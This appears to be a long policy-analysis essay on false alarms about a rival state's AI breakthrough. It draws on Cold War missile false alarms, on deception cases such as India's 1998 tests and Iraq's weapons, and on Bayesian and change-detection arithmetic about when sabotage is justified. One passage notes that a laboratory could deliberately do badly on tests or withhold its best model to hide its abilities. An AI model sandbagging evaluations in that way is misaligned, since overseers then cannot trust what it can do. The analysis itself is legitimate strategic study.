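Petrov had no authority to launch anything, and the system had already alerted the general staff automatically, so popular accounts exaggerate when they make him, as they often do, the only person standing between a false alarm and a nuclear war. He telephoned his superiors and, as the Sun Journal recounts, firmly reported a false alarm. His report surely reduced the danger that night, but it is unknown whether his superiors would have ordered an attack if he had confirmed the launches.

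### A research rocket, January 1995

On 25 January 1995, after the Cold War had ended, scientists in northern Norway launched a large rocket to study the northern lights. On Russian radar it resembled a missile from an American submarine. Petrov had been reassured in 1983 by the small number of missiles detected, but a small number was not reassuring in this case, because Russian planners had long feared that an attack might open with a single warhead exploding high in the atmosphere to blind their radars.

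Norway had told Russia about the planned rocket launch weeks in advance, but the notice had not reached the radar crews. Their warning went up to President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. After several minutes of doubt, tracking showed that the rocket was not heading for Russia. It came down near Spitsbergen about 24 minutes after launch. Some specialists suspect that later accounts exaggerate the danger.

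Real objects had also led to two of the four American threat assessments. On 3 October 1979 a radar in Oregon picked up an old rocket body about to fall out of orbit, and the system reported a missile launched from a submarine. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) quotes Odom as wondering how to use "the remaining four or five minutes". On 15 March 1980 a Soviet crew fired four missiles from the Kuril Islands for training. This was not unusual, but Odom told Brzezinski in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (1980) that the possible path of one missile included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The sensors had correctly detected a launch, but the officers had to find out where the missile was going.

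### Safeguards or luck

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the alarms of June 1980 had not brought the United States close to nuclear war, because people had recognised that the machines' information was false and had taken no irreversible step. A more recent article on Warrior Maven, a defence news site, makes a similar argument. It calls claims of a near miss "greatly exaggerated" and notes that officers never called a missile attack conference.

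Hart and Goldwater's reassurance about the incidents they investigated is persuasive, because a bomber with its engines running is still on the ground and a bomber in the air can be recalled. GAO was less reassured. It wrote in a 1981 report that the false messages had "nearly caused an international crisis", and it told Congress in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions", though neither phrase makes clear what the next step would have been.

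In his 1993 book *The Limits of Safety*, the Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan argued that the false alarms could have ended worse if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a political crisis, according to a summary by the National Security Archive. He also thought they were symptoms of deeper faults in the command system. Officials preferred to blame a cheap chip or a careless individual, so they learned too little from each failure.

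The documents from 1980 support much of this. The message that caused the June alarms was a safeguard. NORAD had begun investigating after the six-second display of 28 May, but had not found the fault when it returned six days later. Programmers then installed a correction, but it did not prevent the false display of 6 June. By July NORAD still could not make the suspected chip fail again in tests, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence in his briefing that reported this. Engineers eventually concluded that the chip had caused the fault.

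Sagan's point about a crisis is much stronger than his point about coincidence in peacetime. In peacetime, possible threats came up about twice a week, so the chance that one would begin during a given 32-minute alarm was about 0.6%. In a crisis, both sides would be moving forces and might be testing missiles, and officers would already think an attack fairly likely. A display that looked absurd on a quiet night in June could then have seemed plausible for several minutes longer.

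Harold Brown, Carter's defence secretary, wrote that the June failures had further weakened his confidence in the computers. He worried that officers might ignore a real warning after repeated false alarms. Marshal Shulman, a senior adviser at the State Department, was disturbed by "complacency" about false alerts. Bruce Blair, a specialist in nuclear command, thought the late-1970s plans to launch missiles while an attack was still under way were also dangerous because they weakened the requirement to confirm the attack first.

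Hart and Goldwater noticed an air of confusion at the command posts after the officers had recognised the error. They asked whether the same people could have handled a real attack that began with stray data, a question their verdict leaves open. An officer who has just dismissed 200 false missiles may be slow to believe the next warning, even if it is real.

### How little survival proves

No false alarm has led to a nuclear war, but that record is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Treat the alarms of 1960, 1979, 1980, 1983 and 1995 as five independent trials, each with the same chance *p* of ending in war. The chance of surviving all five is:

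(1 − *p*)⁵

The highest *p* compatible with the record at 95% confidence is the value that makes this expression equal 0.05, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/5), or about 45%. Even if every alarm had carried a 45% chance of war, there would have been about a 5% chance of getting through all five without one. With a 10% chance per alarm, that figure would have been 59%. Lowering the upper limit to 1% would require about 300 such alarms without a war.

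Hardly anyone would put the true figure near 45%. The reasons for a lower figure are in the details of each case, such as the sensors that detected nothing in June 1980 and the many orders still needed for an attack after an engine was running. Those details deserve far more weight than the fact that nothing happened.

The calculation also assumes that the five alarms were equally dangerous, but they were not. The moon echoes may have carried almost no risk, while a similar error during the Cuban missile crisis might have carried a good deal. The list is also biased, because if one of these alarms had ended in full nuclear war, there might be nobody left to record it. People who study such lists will therefore nearly always find that none of the alarms led to one.

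### How an AI alarm would differ

Missile launches had a known signature. Satellite operators compared each flash of heat with those of earlier Soviet launches, and frequent missile tests showed how many launches a sensor missed. Wainstein and colleagues report that one radio-based system detected 198 of the 210 Soviet long-range missiles tested in 1966 and 1967, a hit rate of 94%. Analysts watching for an AI breakthrough have neither a known signature nor a measured hit rate. Like the Thule crew in its first week, they would have little experience to draw on, but they could not expect a similar series of tests to learn from.

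In missile warning, one type of sensor could also be used to check another. A real attack would have appeared on radar within minutes of the satellites detecting it, so a blank radar screen was strong evidence of a false alarm. An unchanged satellite image of a datacentre is only weak evidence against an informant's report of an AI breakthrough, because a breakthrough could happen without any visible change to the building. When several signs of AI progress do appear together, they often have a single cause, so they may not be independent evidence.

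Brzezinski had minutes to respond to a missile warning, whereas a government that suspected an AI breakthrough would have months or longer, if Hendrycks and Khoja are right about the pace. Officials could question the source again, look for other explanations and consult the right people before deciding anything. But they could also use the time badly. American agencies had about three years to check Curveball's story before the invasion of Iraq, and it gained authority over that period. A long alarm also gives politicians, companies and the press time to commit themselves to a belief.

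The extra time would be most useful if early responses were easy to undo. SAC could tolerate a sensitive alarm because it could start its aircraft engines at the first sign of an attack and switch them off again. A government could similarly increase spying or security at its own laboratories and scale back later, but it could not undo sabotage that had already ruined a training run.

The greatest difference is that waiting reliably settles a missile alarm but not an AI alarm. Within about half an hour, everyone knows whether a missile attack was real. When the Pentagon's screen showed that 220 missiles had already landed, the people reading it could tell from their own survival that it was wrong. They could then trace the fault and repair it. An AI alarm has no such deadline. If six months pass without a startling product or a new weapon, the rival may have had nothing, may have failed,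 or may be using its system in secret. Waiting can still help, as it did with the Q* rumours at OpenAI, which outsiders could assess once the company had released the model behind them. But a state that had made a breakthrough would have strong reasons not to release it, and a government watching from outside would not know when it had waited long enough.

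## Deliberate deception: hiding, bluffing and provocation

The missile-warning failures of 1979 and 1980 were accidents, so engineers could try to fix the faults that caused them. A rival that misleads on purpose can see which of its tricks work and adapt them. It might hide a real AI project to avoid an attack, or exaggerate a weak one to gain respect. A third party might plant evidence against one of two rivals in the hope that the other will attack.

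Hiding a breakthrough mainly causes rivals to miss it, while bluffing and planted evidence cause false alarms. Visible secrecy can also cause false alarms, because rivals may think a government is hiding a breakthrough when it is only hiding an embarrassment.

### India's nuclear tests

In late 1995 American analysts noticed signs that India was preparing a nuclear test at Pokhran, in the Rajasthan desert. Burr (2013), who edited the declassified documents, reports that the satellite photographs were "as clear as mud". The American ambassador nevertheless demanded that India stop. *Denial and Deception in the Indian Nuclear Test* (Clark, 2021) reports that when Indian officials asked why he suspected a test, he showed them satellite images. India suspended its preparations, but it had learned which signs American analysts looked for.

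A new Indian government took office in March 1998, after promising in its manifesto to "exercise the option to induct nuclear weapons". On 11 May India set off three nuclear devices at Pokhran. "We had zero warning," an official close to the CIA said in *India blasts take U.S. intelligence by surprise* (1998).

Clark describes how India hid the preparations. Crews worked at night, and visiting scientists travelled under false names and dressed as soldiers. Even senior cabinet ministers did not know about the decision to test. Indian diplomats promised their American counterparts that there would be no surprise. India also prepared a minor missile test on the opposite side of the country and made it look more important, which reportedly drew American satellites away from Pokhran.

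Concealment let India complete its test before anyone could press it to stop. Hiding the work probably had few drawbacks beyond making it slower and more awkward, and India faced a penalty for its diplomats' promises only if somebody caught them lying.

India's deception may explain only part of the surprise. *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests* (Best, 1998), a report for Congress, notes that American agencies watched Pokhran regularly but not constantly, and collected more images than they could examine. Analysts also tended to dismiss actions that seemed irrational to them. Jeffrey Richelson, who obtained many of the documents, told DNA India that the surprise was partly an American failure and partly an Indian success. India therefore showed only that concealment can work against an observer who isn't watching closely.

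India also had to keep its secret only until the explosions, which seismic stations recorded at once. A state with a secret AI breakthrough could go on hiding it while using it.

### Soviet bombers over Moscow

The most famous Cold War bluff may not have happened as people tell it. At an air show near Moscow in July 1955, the Soviet Union supposedly flew the same few bombers past foreign observers repeatedly to make its fleet look larger. MiGFlug's *The M-4 Bison* (2026) gives what it calls the most repeated version, in which ten Bison heavy bombers flew past, circled out of sight and returned with eight others, so observers counted 28. Arms Control Wonk (2012) says the same ten bombers, of two types, passed six times, which would have looked like 60. MiGFlug, which sells flights in military jets and relies partly on Wikipedia, adds that historians disagree about whether anyone intended a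 deception.

The alarm, known as the bomber gap, had begun before the show. *Communist Parades as an Intelligence Target* (David, 2018) describes a briefing outline from the spring of 1955, apparently for the US National Security Council. Up to ten Bisons had flown together in rehearsals for the May Day parade, and the US Air Force combined this sighting with estimates of what Soviet factories could produce. It had previously expected 50 Bisons to be in service by mid-1957, but now expected the Soviet Union to build 55 by the end of 1955 and 247 by the end of 1957.

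Ten bombers flying together must be ten separate aircraft, not five flying past twice. The Air Force had counted real aircraft and then extrapolated too far, so any trick in July would have reinforced a mistake it had already made. Flights by American U-2 spy planes in 1956 and 1957 showed that the fleet was much smaller than the Air Force had estimated. The Soviet Union built only about 93 Bisons in all, according to MiGFlug.

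A government that bluffs about its strength hopes to deter its rivals until it catches up. Extra laps by a few bombers would have cost little more than fuel, and Khrushchev's later boast about mass-producing missiles, a much better documented bluff, cost even less. The American response did the Soviet Union more harm than the expense did, because Congress gave Strategic Air Command hundreds of millions of extra dollars.

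### Saddam Hussein's missing weapons

Iraq had destroyed its chemical and biological weapons by 2003 but had never convinced the United States of this. A common explanation is that Saddam Hussein wanted Iran, which he had fought from 1980 to 1988, to believe he still had them. He gave this view some support after his capture. The Irish Times' *Saddam saw Iran as main enemy, records suggest* quotes an FBI summary from June 2004 in which he called Iran "the major factor" in his refusal to readmit inspectors. He said he worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weaknesses than about how the United States would react. Investigators who questioned his former officials also concluded that he had felt a need to bluff, though one close associate said Saddam had never discussed deception as a policy.

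Recordings of Saddam's meetings suggest a different motive. *Sanctions with Inspectors*, which uses these recordings, finds "no new evidence" that he was bluffing to deter Iran or his enemies at home. In 1991 Iraq secretly destroyed most of its undeclared weapons, along with records that could have proved their destruction. Its leaders hoped that inspections would soon end. They feared that each new admission would bring more punishment, so they generally admitted only what inspectors already knew. *Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020) describes how neither further revelations nor continued denial seemed likely to end the sanctions. In 1998 Saddam told his own colleagues, "We have nothing; not even one screw," because he felt he had to assure them that Iraq was not hiding weapons.

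A scholar writing on the blog Duck of Minerva still finds it implausible that Saddam was merely unable to prove his innocence, and argues that he obscured the truth on purpose because Iran and potential rebels in Iraq were also watching. The recordings are better evidence of his thinking in the 1990s than the explanation he gave in prison, where he may have preferred to seem cunning. According to *Saddam Hussein Talks to the FBI* (Battle, 2009), he also said that destroying weapons without UN supervision had been a mistake, which would be odd if he had wanted the uncertainty. Fear of Iran was probably one of his motives, but the evidence does not establish a deliberate strategy of bluffing.

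If Saddam Hussein was bluffing about having weapons of mass destruction, he saved the expense of keeping real ones, and the cheapest way to suggest he had them was to keep inspectors out. But he could not send that signal to Iran alone. The United States saw it too and eventually invaded.

Saddam Hussein's motive made little difference to what foreign analysts saw, because a government hiding old crimes obstructs inspectors in much the same way as one hiding weapons. After Hussein Kamel defected in 1995, Iraq handed over a large collection of documents. The CIA later judged this a genuine attempt to come clean, but at the time it convinced American analysts that Iraq was an expert deceiver. A Chinese laboratory could create similar suspicion today by hiding smuggled chips or how much it had copied from an American model.

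### Evidence planted by a third party

A third state, a militant group opposed to AI, or a company that wanted a competitor's datacentre out of action might gain if the United States and China damaged each other's AI projects. Planting a forged document would cost very little, but both powers could turn against the forger if they found out.

The forged papers about Iraqi uranium from Niger reached the CIA without any help from Iraq. Whatever the forgers wanted, the case shows that false evidence about a state can come from someone other than that state. Governments should allow for the possibility that someone will use such evidence to provoke a conflict over AI, but nobody can say how likely this is.

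A third party has fewer ways to deceive than a rival does. It cannot build a datacentre in the Chinese interior or order a Chinese laboratory to stop publishing, so it would have to use documents, messages, pictures and informants, which are also the easiest evidence to fake. If an alarm rests entirely on such evidence, a third party could be behind it. A real construction site would largely rule that out, though the rival could still be bluffing.

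A third party could also sabotage a datacentre and let its owner blame the wrong country. A policy like MAIM might make this easier, because rival governments would already expect sabotage from each other.

### Deception in the arithmetic

The warning system in the earlier example had a hit rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%. Suppose that a rival with no breakthrough fakes the signal in 20% of the quarters in which it would not otherwise appear. The false-positive rate then becomes:

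5% + (20% × 95%) = 24%

The likelihood ratio falls from 18 to 3.75 (90% ÷ 24%). With a base rate of 1%, the probability of a breakthrough after an alarm falls from 15% to under 4%.

Better sensors would hardly help. A sensor that caught every real breakthrough and had no accidental alarms would still detect the faked signals, so its likelihood ratio would be 100% ÷ 20%, or 5. In general, if a rival fakes a signal with probability *d* when it has no breakthrough, the likelihood ratio cannot exceed 1 ÷ *d*. To do better, a government has to find signals that its rival fakes less often, usually because faking them takes more money or effort.

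A second signal adds very little if the same deception campaign produced both. Suppose the rival fakes two signals together in 20% of the quarters without a breakthrough, and the signals are otherwise independent. The probability of a breakthrough after seeing both is then about 4%, compared with 77% if the rival fakes nothing.

Hiding lowers the hit rate. Silence is reassuring only if a real breakthrough would probably have set off the alarm. If the rival hides half of the breakthroughs that the system would otherwise detect, the hit rate drops from 90% to 45%, and silence becomes much less reassuring.

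| What the rival does | Hit rate | False-positive rate | Likelihood ratio of an alarm | Chance of a breakthrough after an alarm | Chance after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither hides nor fakes | 90% | 5% | 18 | 15% | 0.1% |
| Fakes signals | 90% | 24% | 3.75 | 3.6% | 0.1% |
| Hides half its breakthroughs | 45% | 5% | 9 | 8.3% | 0.6% |
| Does both | 45% | 24% | 1.9 | 1.9% | 0.7% |

Against a rival that both hides breakthroughs and bluffs, the system is nearly useless. An alarm raises the probability of a breakthrough only from 1% to 1.9%, and the absence of one lowers it to 0.7%. If the rival hid three-quarters of its breakthroughs, the hit rate would be 22.5%, slightly below the false-positive rate, and an alarm would be weak evidence against a breakthrough.

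Nobody can measure how often a rival would lie, so officials have to guess. Suspecting deception should usually make them less certain about what they have seen. Analysts of Iraq did the opposite when a wall contradicted the account of the informant Curveball, and they explained the wall away as an Iraqi trick.

### What a threat of sabotage encourages

Arnold expects a state that fears sabotage to understate its progress. In AI Frontiers, he calls this rational even though it would make MAIM less stable, especially if the rival found out.

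Iraq's nuclear programme supports his argument. *Sanctions with Inspectors* reports that Israeli saboteurs attacked reactor parts bound for Iraq in 1979, and that Israel bombed and destroyed the reactor in June 1981. Saddam responded by hiding the programme and giving it more resources, and it grew. His scientists avoided foreign purchases that might alert intelligence agencies, which ruled out some of the main routes to a bomb. Israel began to hear about the secret uranium work only in 1989, and the United States discovered its full extent after the 1991 war.

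An AI laboratory can hide its abilities by keeping its best model private and releasing a weaker one, losing only some sales and prestige. Large amounts of compute are harder to hide, so a hidden project would probably have to stay small, as the AI Futures Project's covert-project estimate assumes.

The threat of sabotage can also give states a reason to bluff. MAIM is directed at unfinished projects, so a state might claim to have finished in the hope that its rival would think it was too late to attack. It might also exaggerate a project before negotiations so that it could offer to give the project up. These bluffs are dangerous because a rival that believes in the project but doubts that it is finished has a strong reason to attack immediately. They are also hard to sustain if the rival asks for proof, because a laboratory can deliberately do badly on a test but cannot solve problems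 beyond its model's ability when somebody else chooses them.

A government that wants to appear behind in AI may have little control over a chief executive who is telling investors that AGI is near.

If a state publishes the trigger for its response, a rival knows exactly what to avoid. If the United States announced that it would respond to any site above a certain size, China could keep each site just below it. A state that wanted to look dangerous could build a large shell with few chips inside, although this would be expensive and could invite an attack. But a trigger kept entirely secret can't deter anyone. A government could announce what it forbids, such as fully automated AI research, while keeping secret the indicators it uses to detect violations.

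That secrecy would be difficult to maintain once the government accused its rival. Even a successful accusation can make later deception harder to detect. Many observers credit the American protest of 1995 with stopping India's nuclear test that year, but the photographs it relied on also helped India hide its next test.

### Cheaper forgeries

AI has made convincing fakes much easier to make. In mid-2025 somebody used it to imitate the voice and writing style of the American secretary of state, Marco Rubio, in messages to several officials, including three foreign ministers. The attempt apparently failed, but a few years earlier it would have required a skilled impersonator. Scientific American's *War is getting harder to hide from space* reported in June 2026 that people can also use AI to alter real satellite images or invent new ones.

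States still use physical fakes. According to Scientific American, Russia and Ukraine have put out inflatable and wooden tanks, and Russia has painted the outlines of bombers on runways. These can mislead a government even when it uses its own satellites. A forged image can do so only if someone gets it into the system that delivers the pictures, so AI forgery is a greater threat to leaked and purchased images than to those an agency takes itself.

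Igor Morić of Princeton University calculates that commercial satellites together could photograph every place on Earth every few hours, so a forged picture of a new datacentre might soon be disproved. But companies decide when to release their pictures. During the 2026 war with Iran, the satellite company Planet Labs announced a 14-day delay in releasing pictures of parts of the Middle East. A forgery that appeared during such a delay could create political pressure before anyone outside government could disprove it.

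Documents and recorded conversations from inside a laboratory are harder to check, because there may be no second copy. Forgers once gave themselves away with careless mistakes, like the impossible date in the Niger papers. AI can remove many of these mistakes and produce a whole archive of consistent emails, so consistency is now weaker evidence that a document is real. In the earlier formula, if easier forgery raised the chance of a faked document from 2% to 20%, the highest possible likelihood ratio would fall from 50 to 5.

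When forgery is easy, governments can also miss real breakthroughs. If an informant brought out genuine records of one, the rival could call them AI fakes, and a government recently embarrassed by a forgery might believe that claim.

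## The cost of acting late against the cost of acting on a false alarm

After allowing for every error and deception, officials may still see, for example, a 15% chance that the rival has made a breakthrough, and must then decide whether that justifies sabotage.

### The threshold for action

Let *p* be the probability that the alarm is true. Suppose that acting costs *C* whether the alarm is true or false, and that if it is true, action has a chance *q* of preventing a loss *V*. On average, acting then saves *p* × *q* × *V* and costs *C*, so it is worthwhile when:

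*p* > *C* ÷ (*qV*)

If *V* is 100 and action costs 10 and always works, the threshold is 10%, so a government that puts the probability of a breakthrough at 15% after one alarm should act. If action works only three times in ten, the threshold rises to 33%, and the same government should not act. If action costs 40 and still works three times in ten, the threshold is 133%. The government should then not act even if it is certain of the breakthrough, because the cost of 40 exceeds the average saving of 30.

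The largest part of *C* is often the risk of war. Suppose sabotage has a chance *r* of starting a war as harmful as the breakthrough itself. *C* is then at least *rV*, so *p* has to exceed *r* ÷ *q*, however large *V* is. If sabotage works in 30% of cases and starts such a war in 10%, the alarm must be more than 33% likely to be true. If sabotage is more likely to start the war than to work, no evidence can justify it, because *p* would have to exceed 100%.

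People sometimes argue that losing to a superintelligent rival would be so terrible that any chance of it justifies action. Raising *V* a hundredfold to reflect this, while leaving *C* at 10, makes sense only if the action carries almost no risk of nuclear war, which would be terrible on the same scale. With *V* at 10,000 and *C* at 10, the threshold for acting falls to 0.1% if the action always works. That is below the 1% base rate in the earlier examples, so a government following the rule would attack without waiting for an alarm.

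### Waiting for another signal

The formula compares acting now with never acting, but a government can usually wait and look again. Suppose it puts the probability of a real breakthrough at 15%, action costs 10 and would certainly work today, and *V* is 100. Acting at once costs 10. If the government instead waits a month for a second, independent signal of the same quality and acts only if that signal appears, the average cost is about 3.3, including the harm from real breakthroughs that the second signal misses.

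During that month, a real breakthrough might become impossible to sabotage. Waiting is still the better choice unless the chance of this reaches about one in two.

The advantage of waiting shrinks if the second signal tends to be wrong when the first is. If the second signal would appear half the time when the first is false, the average loss from waiting is about 7, and acting at once is better once the chance that the project becomes unstoppable reaches about one in five. Waiting a month has no benefit if it brings no new evidence.

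### The price of fewer false alarms

Statisticians have studied a more general version of this problem, called quickest detection, since the mid-20th century. They ask how an observer can notice a change in noisy evidence as soon as possible without constant false alarms. Albert Shiryaev, a Soviet mathematician, analysed the case in which the observer starts with a base rate. The observer updates the probability of a change as evidence arrives and raises the alarm when that probability crosses a threshold.

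The American statistician Gary Lorden found a way to compare detection methods without knowing a base rate. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of his work, explains that in 1971 he fixed the average time to a false alarm and looked for the method with the shortest worst-case detection delay.

The best method by Lorden's criterion is the CUSUM, or "cumulative sum". Each month, analysts would add the logarithm of the new evidence's likelihood ratio to a running total. Signs of a breakthrough raise the total and reassuring evidence lowers it, but never below zero. The analysts would raise the alarm when the total passed a fixed level. According to *Real-time financial surveillance via quickest change-point detection methods* (2015), setting that level at the logarithm of the desired number of months between false alarms is enough to make the average gap at least that long.

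The resulting delay is roughly:

delay ≈ ln(average time between false alarms) ÷ information per period

Here "ln" is the natural logarithm, and evidence is measured in nats. One nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7, so 0.5 nats a month typically multiplies them by about 1.65 each month after a breakthrough. A sign would provide about 0.5 nats a month if it appeared in half the months after a breakthrough and a tenth of the months before.

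At 0.5 nats a month, a government that accepts one false alarm every ten years will detect a breakthrough after about 9.6 months. If it accepts only one every hundred years, the delay rises by about 4.6 months, to about 14.2 months.

The next table applies the formula to two other kinds of evidence. The first comes from the warning system in the earlier examples, with a 90% hit rate and a 5% false-positive rate, assuming it gives a fresh reading every month. The second comes from the same system when the rival hides half its breakthroughs and often fakes signals.

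| Average time between false alarms | Delay with no deception (2.4 nats a month) | Delay at 0.5 nats a month | Delay with hiding and faking (0.1 nats a month) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 month | 5 months | 24 months |
| 10 years | 2 months | 9.6 months | 46 months |
| 100 years | 3 months | 14.2 months | 68 months |

The quality of the evidence matters far more than the government's tolerance for false alarms. Even a government willing to accept one false alarm a year would need about two years to notice a deceptive rival's breakthrough.

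These delays depend on assumptions that AI monitoring would rarely meet. The simple formula requires that each month's evidence be independent of the last, that the change be sudden and permanent, and that analysts know how often each sign appears before and after a breakthrough. It is most accurate when false alarms are very rare. It also gives an average delay, so some detections would take much longer.

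Several of these assumptions make the estimates too optimistic. *Minimax Robust Quickest Change Detection* (2009) shows how to design a test when the observer knows the patterns only roughly, though this test should be slower than one built on the right patterns. *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (2026) studies a change that becomes fainter as the observer demands fewer false alarms. The information per period then shrinks towards zero, and the delay grows faster than logarithmically. A laboratory that automated its research gradually would also produce weak evidence at first, even if it were not trying to hide anything.

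### Takeoff speed as a limit on waiting

A delay of 9.6 months is slightly longer than most estimates of the American lead over China, which run from four to nine months. For a government considering sabotage, a better comparison is with how long a rival's project can still be stopped after its breakthrough begins. That depends on the speed of takeoff, the period in which AI that automates its own research develops into superintelligence.

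Hendrycks and colleagues imagine a decade of progress in one year. At that pace, a government that took 9.6 months to notice would be eight years of ordinary progress behind. If takeoff lasted three years, the same government would still have more than two years to respond. Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, expects something between these cases. His paper *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* argues that a takeoff lasting months to years would probably give China time to notice an American project and react, though an unexpected leap in algorithms could catch China unprepared.

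A fast takeoff would make a reliable alarm very hard to achieve. If the takeoff lasts six months and officials need three to prepare and carry out a response, analysts have three months to detect it. At 0.5 nats of evidence a month, under the formula, they can do this only if the government accepts a false alarm roughly every four and a half months. Keeping false alarms ten years apart would require about 1.6 nats a month, more than three times as much.

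Takeoff speed also depends on the rival's compute. The AI Futures Project's *Plan A* estimates that a project with a tenth of the compute would take about six times as long to go through takeoff, with an 80% range of 3.5 to eight times. Washington might therefore have more time to study a Chinese takeoff than Beijing would have for an American one, if China really had much less compute and could not steal American research results.

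A long wait before any breakthrough leaves more time for false alarms. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers from the American research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is the ambiguous period before AGI arrives, when states have to guess at each other's abilities. She assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. If false alarms come once every ten years on average, the chance of at least one is 78% over 15 years, compared with 18% over two years.

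Kreps concludes that faster and more open development could be safer. The arithmetic supports her worry about a long period of ambiguity, but her remedy depends on development being open as well as fast. Miles Brundage argues in the same collection that an unrestrained race tempts companies to neglect safety and makes crises more likely. A fast, secret race would also leave less time to check an alarm.

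### The case for acting early

The argument for a low threshold is that acting late is harder to recover from than acting on a false alarm. A state that acts on a false alarm can apologise, pay compensation and repair relations, but one that lets a rival become dominant may never get another chance to resist. It may also have only a few months in which to act.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, suggest that the United States or China might risk nuclear war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis. They think this especially likely if the rival's AI were evidently in an intelligence explosion, with each generation rapidly building a better one. But they also say that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and they find it hard to imagine leaders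 attacking a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless.

Burdette and Demelash (2025) reach a similar judgment in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND analysis of three scenarios. They found that the probability of war was low in absolute terms, and that a state would be more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. If so, a false alarm might be more dangerous when it leads the state that is ahead to believe its rival is about to catch up.

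Their explanation of what drives such attacks closely fits the formula. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, lists their four variables: the expected shift in power, the effectiveness of an attack, its cost, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. Effectiveness is *q*, cost is *C*, and the other two largely determine *V*. The pressure to attack is greatest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and a lasting military advantage to whoever gets it first.

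Clark concludes that experts who convince leaders that AI is immensely powerful may also make an attack more likely. In the formula, they raise *V*, which lowers the threshold, so the government will act on more false alarms.

Delaney gives a rough probability for each step in the sequence. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gives a 60% chance that it would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage or attack. He then gives a 60% chance that the United States would back down instead of risking a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three happen.

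A false alarm could start the same sequence. For Beijing, the chance that Washington would back down is a rough estimate of *q*. If half of the remaining 40% of cases, in which Washington didn't back down, ended in a war as harmful as the breakthrough, Beijing would need to be at least 33% sure that the alarm was true to justify acting.

### Would a breakthrough bring dominance?

James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, thinks most people overestimate *V*. In his chapter of the RAND and Perry World House collection, he argues that AGI is unlikely to free any state from the threat of nuclear retaliation. To disarm a nuclear power, an attacker would have to find and destroy its submarines, mobile launchers and bombers at nearly the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody could rehearse under real conditions. The defender could respond by using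 decoys, or by hiding weapons in the oceans or even inside the attacker's own country.

Fearon's example is North Korea, whose economy is tiny compared with its enemies' but whose nuclear weapons make an invasion extremely dangerous. If he is right, a state that fell behind in AI could still protect its most vital interests. But it might lose territory that matters less, and Fearon admits he would have no answer to an AI that could control people's minds on a large scale.

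Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, agree that dominance would be technically demanding, and add that a rival might doubt whether the United States would use such power to destroy it. Suppose Chinese leaders think there is a 50% chance that a breakthrough would make dominance possible, and a 50% chance that the United States would then use it against them. If the loss would be 100, *V* is only 25. For an action that costs 10 and always works, the threshold rises from 10% to 40%. If the action works only three times in ten, it isn't justified even when the breakthrough is certain.

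A leading state can therefore make itself safer from its rival's false alarms by seeming less threatening. Patell and Guest suggest making public commitments and training AI systems to respect other countries' sovereignty. Such promises are hard to make credible, because a state that became dominant would have less reason to keep them, but they only have to persuade an already uncertain rival to keep waiting.

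Even if Fearon is right, leaders may not share his view. In another chapter of the book by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller warns that leaders who wrongly think a rival is about to neutralise their nuclear weapons could attack for that reason alone. A false alarm can involve two mistakes, one about whether the breakthrough has happened and another about what it would allow the rival to do.

### What sabotage could achieve

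Sabotage may only postpone a breakthrough, in which case *V* should count the value of the delay instead of the whole loss. That value could be considerable. The AI Futures Project estimates that destroying 90% of a project's compute would stretch a one-year takeoff to about six years. If the same relationship held for smaller losses, destroying half would stretch it only to about 1.7 years. To benefit, the attacker would have to use the extra time well, for example by catching up or negotiating a mutual slowdown.

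Success also depends on the project remaining easy to find and damage. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), it probably is for now, but this could change. Delaney notes that a country could move its work into hardened underground datacentres or spread training across many sites. These precautions would lower *q* and discourage an attack on a false alarm. They would also make the project harder to observe, so its rival would have less evidence to tell a false alarm from a real one.

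Retaliation is hardest to predict for milder attacks. Mueller thinks that a large missile strike on American or Chinese infrastructure would clearly risk nuclear war, while some subtle or limited attacks would carry very little risk of it. Neither side can be sure in advance where the boundary between the two kinds of attack lies. A hidden attack may be less likely to provoke a war, but it may also do less damage, so the ratio of *r* to *q* may not improve.

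Some strategists would rather reduce the harm from a rival's breakthrough than try to prevent one. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend making the American AI industry more resilient and preparing defences against new AI-enabled weapons. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* also recommends restraint, assurance and resilience over threats of attack. Such preparations lower *V* and are useful even without an alarm. They are less useful if a breakthrough would overwhelm any defence.

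### Vemork, 1943

During the Second World War, the Allies repeatedly attacked part of a German nuclear programme that was far from producing a bomb. The Vemork plant in occupied Norway made heavy water, which German physicists wanted for a reactor that could have produced plutonium for a weapon. Norwegian informants told Britain that Germany had ordered a large increase in heavy water production, and Allied officials feared that Germany was ahead of them.

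The first raid, in November 1942, failed when two gliders carrying British soldiers crashed. Forty-one men died, including survivors whom the Germans executed. On the night of 27 February 1943, Norwegian commandos blew up the plant's heavy-water equipment, destroying about 500 kilograms of heavy water, and escaped without losing anyone. The plant was producing again within months. American bombers attacked it that November and killed about 20 civilians. In February 1944 saboteurs sank a ferry carrying heavy water towards Germany, killing 18 people.

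In early 1942, the German army concluded that a bomb would come too late to affect the war and gave up control of the project. German physicists continued with small reactor experiments but never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction. The Allies became confident of this only after their investigators captured German papers in Strasbourg in late 1944.

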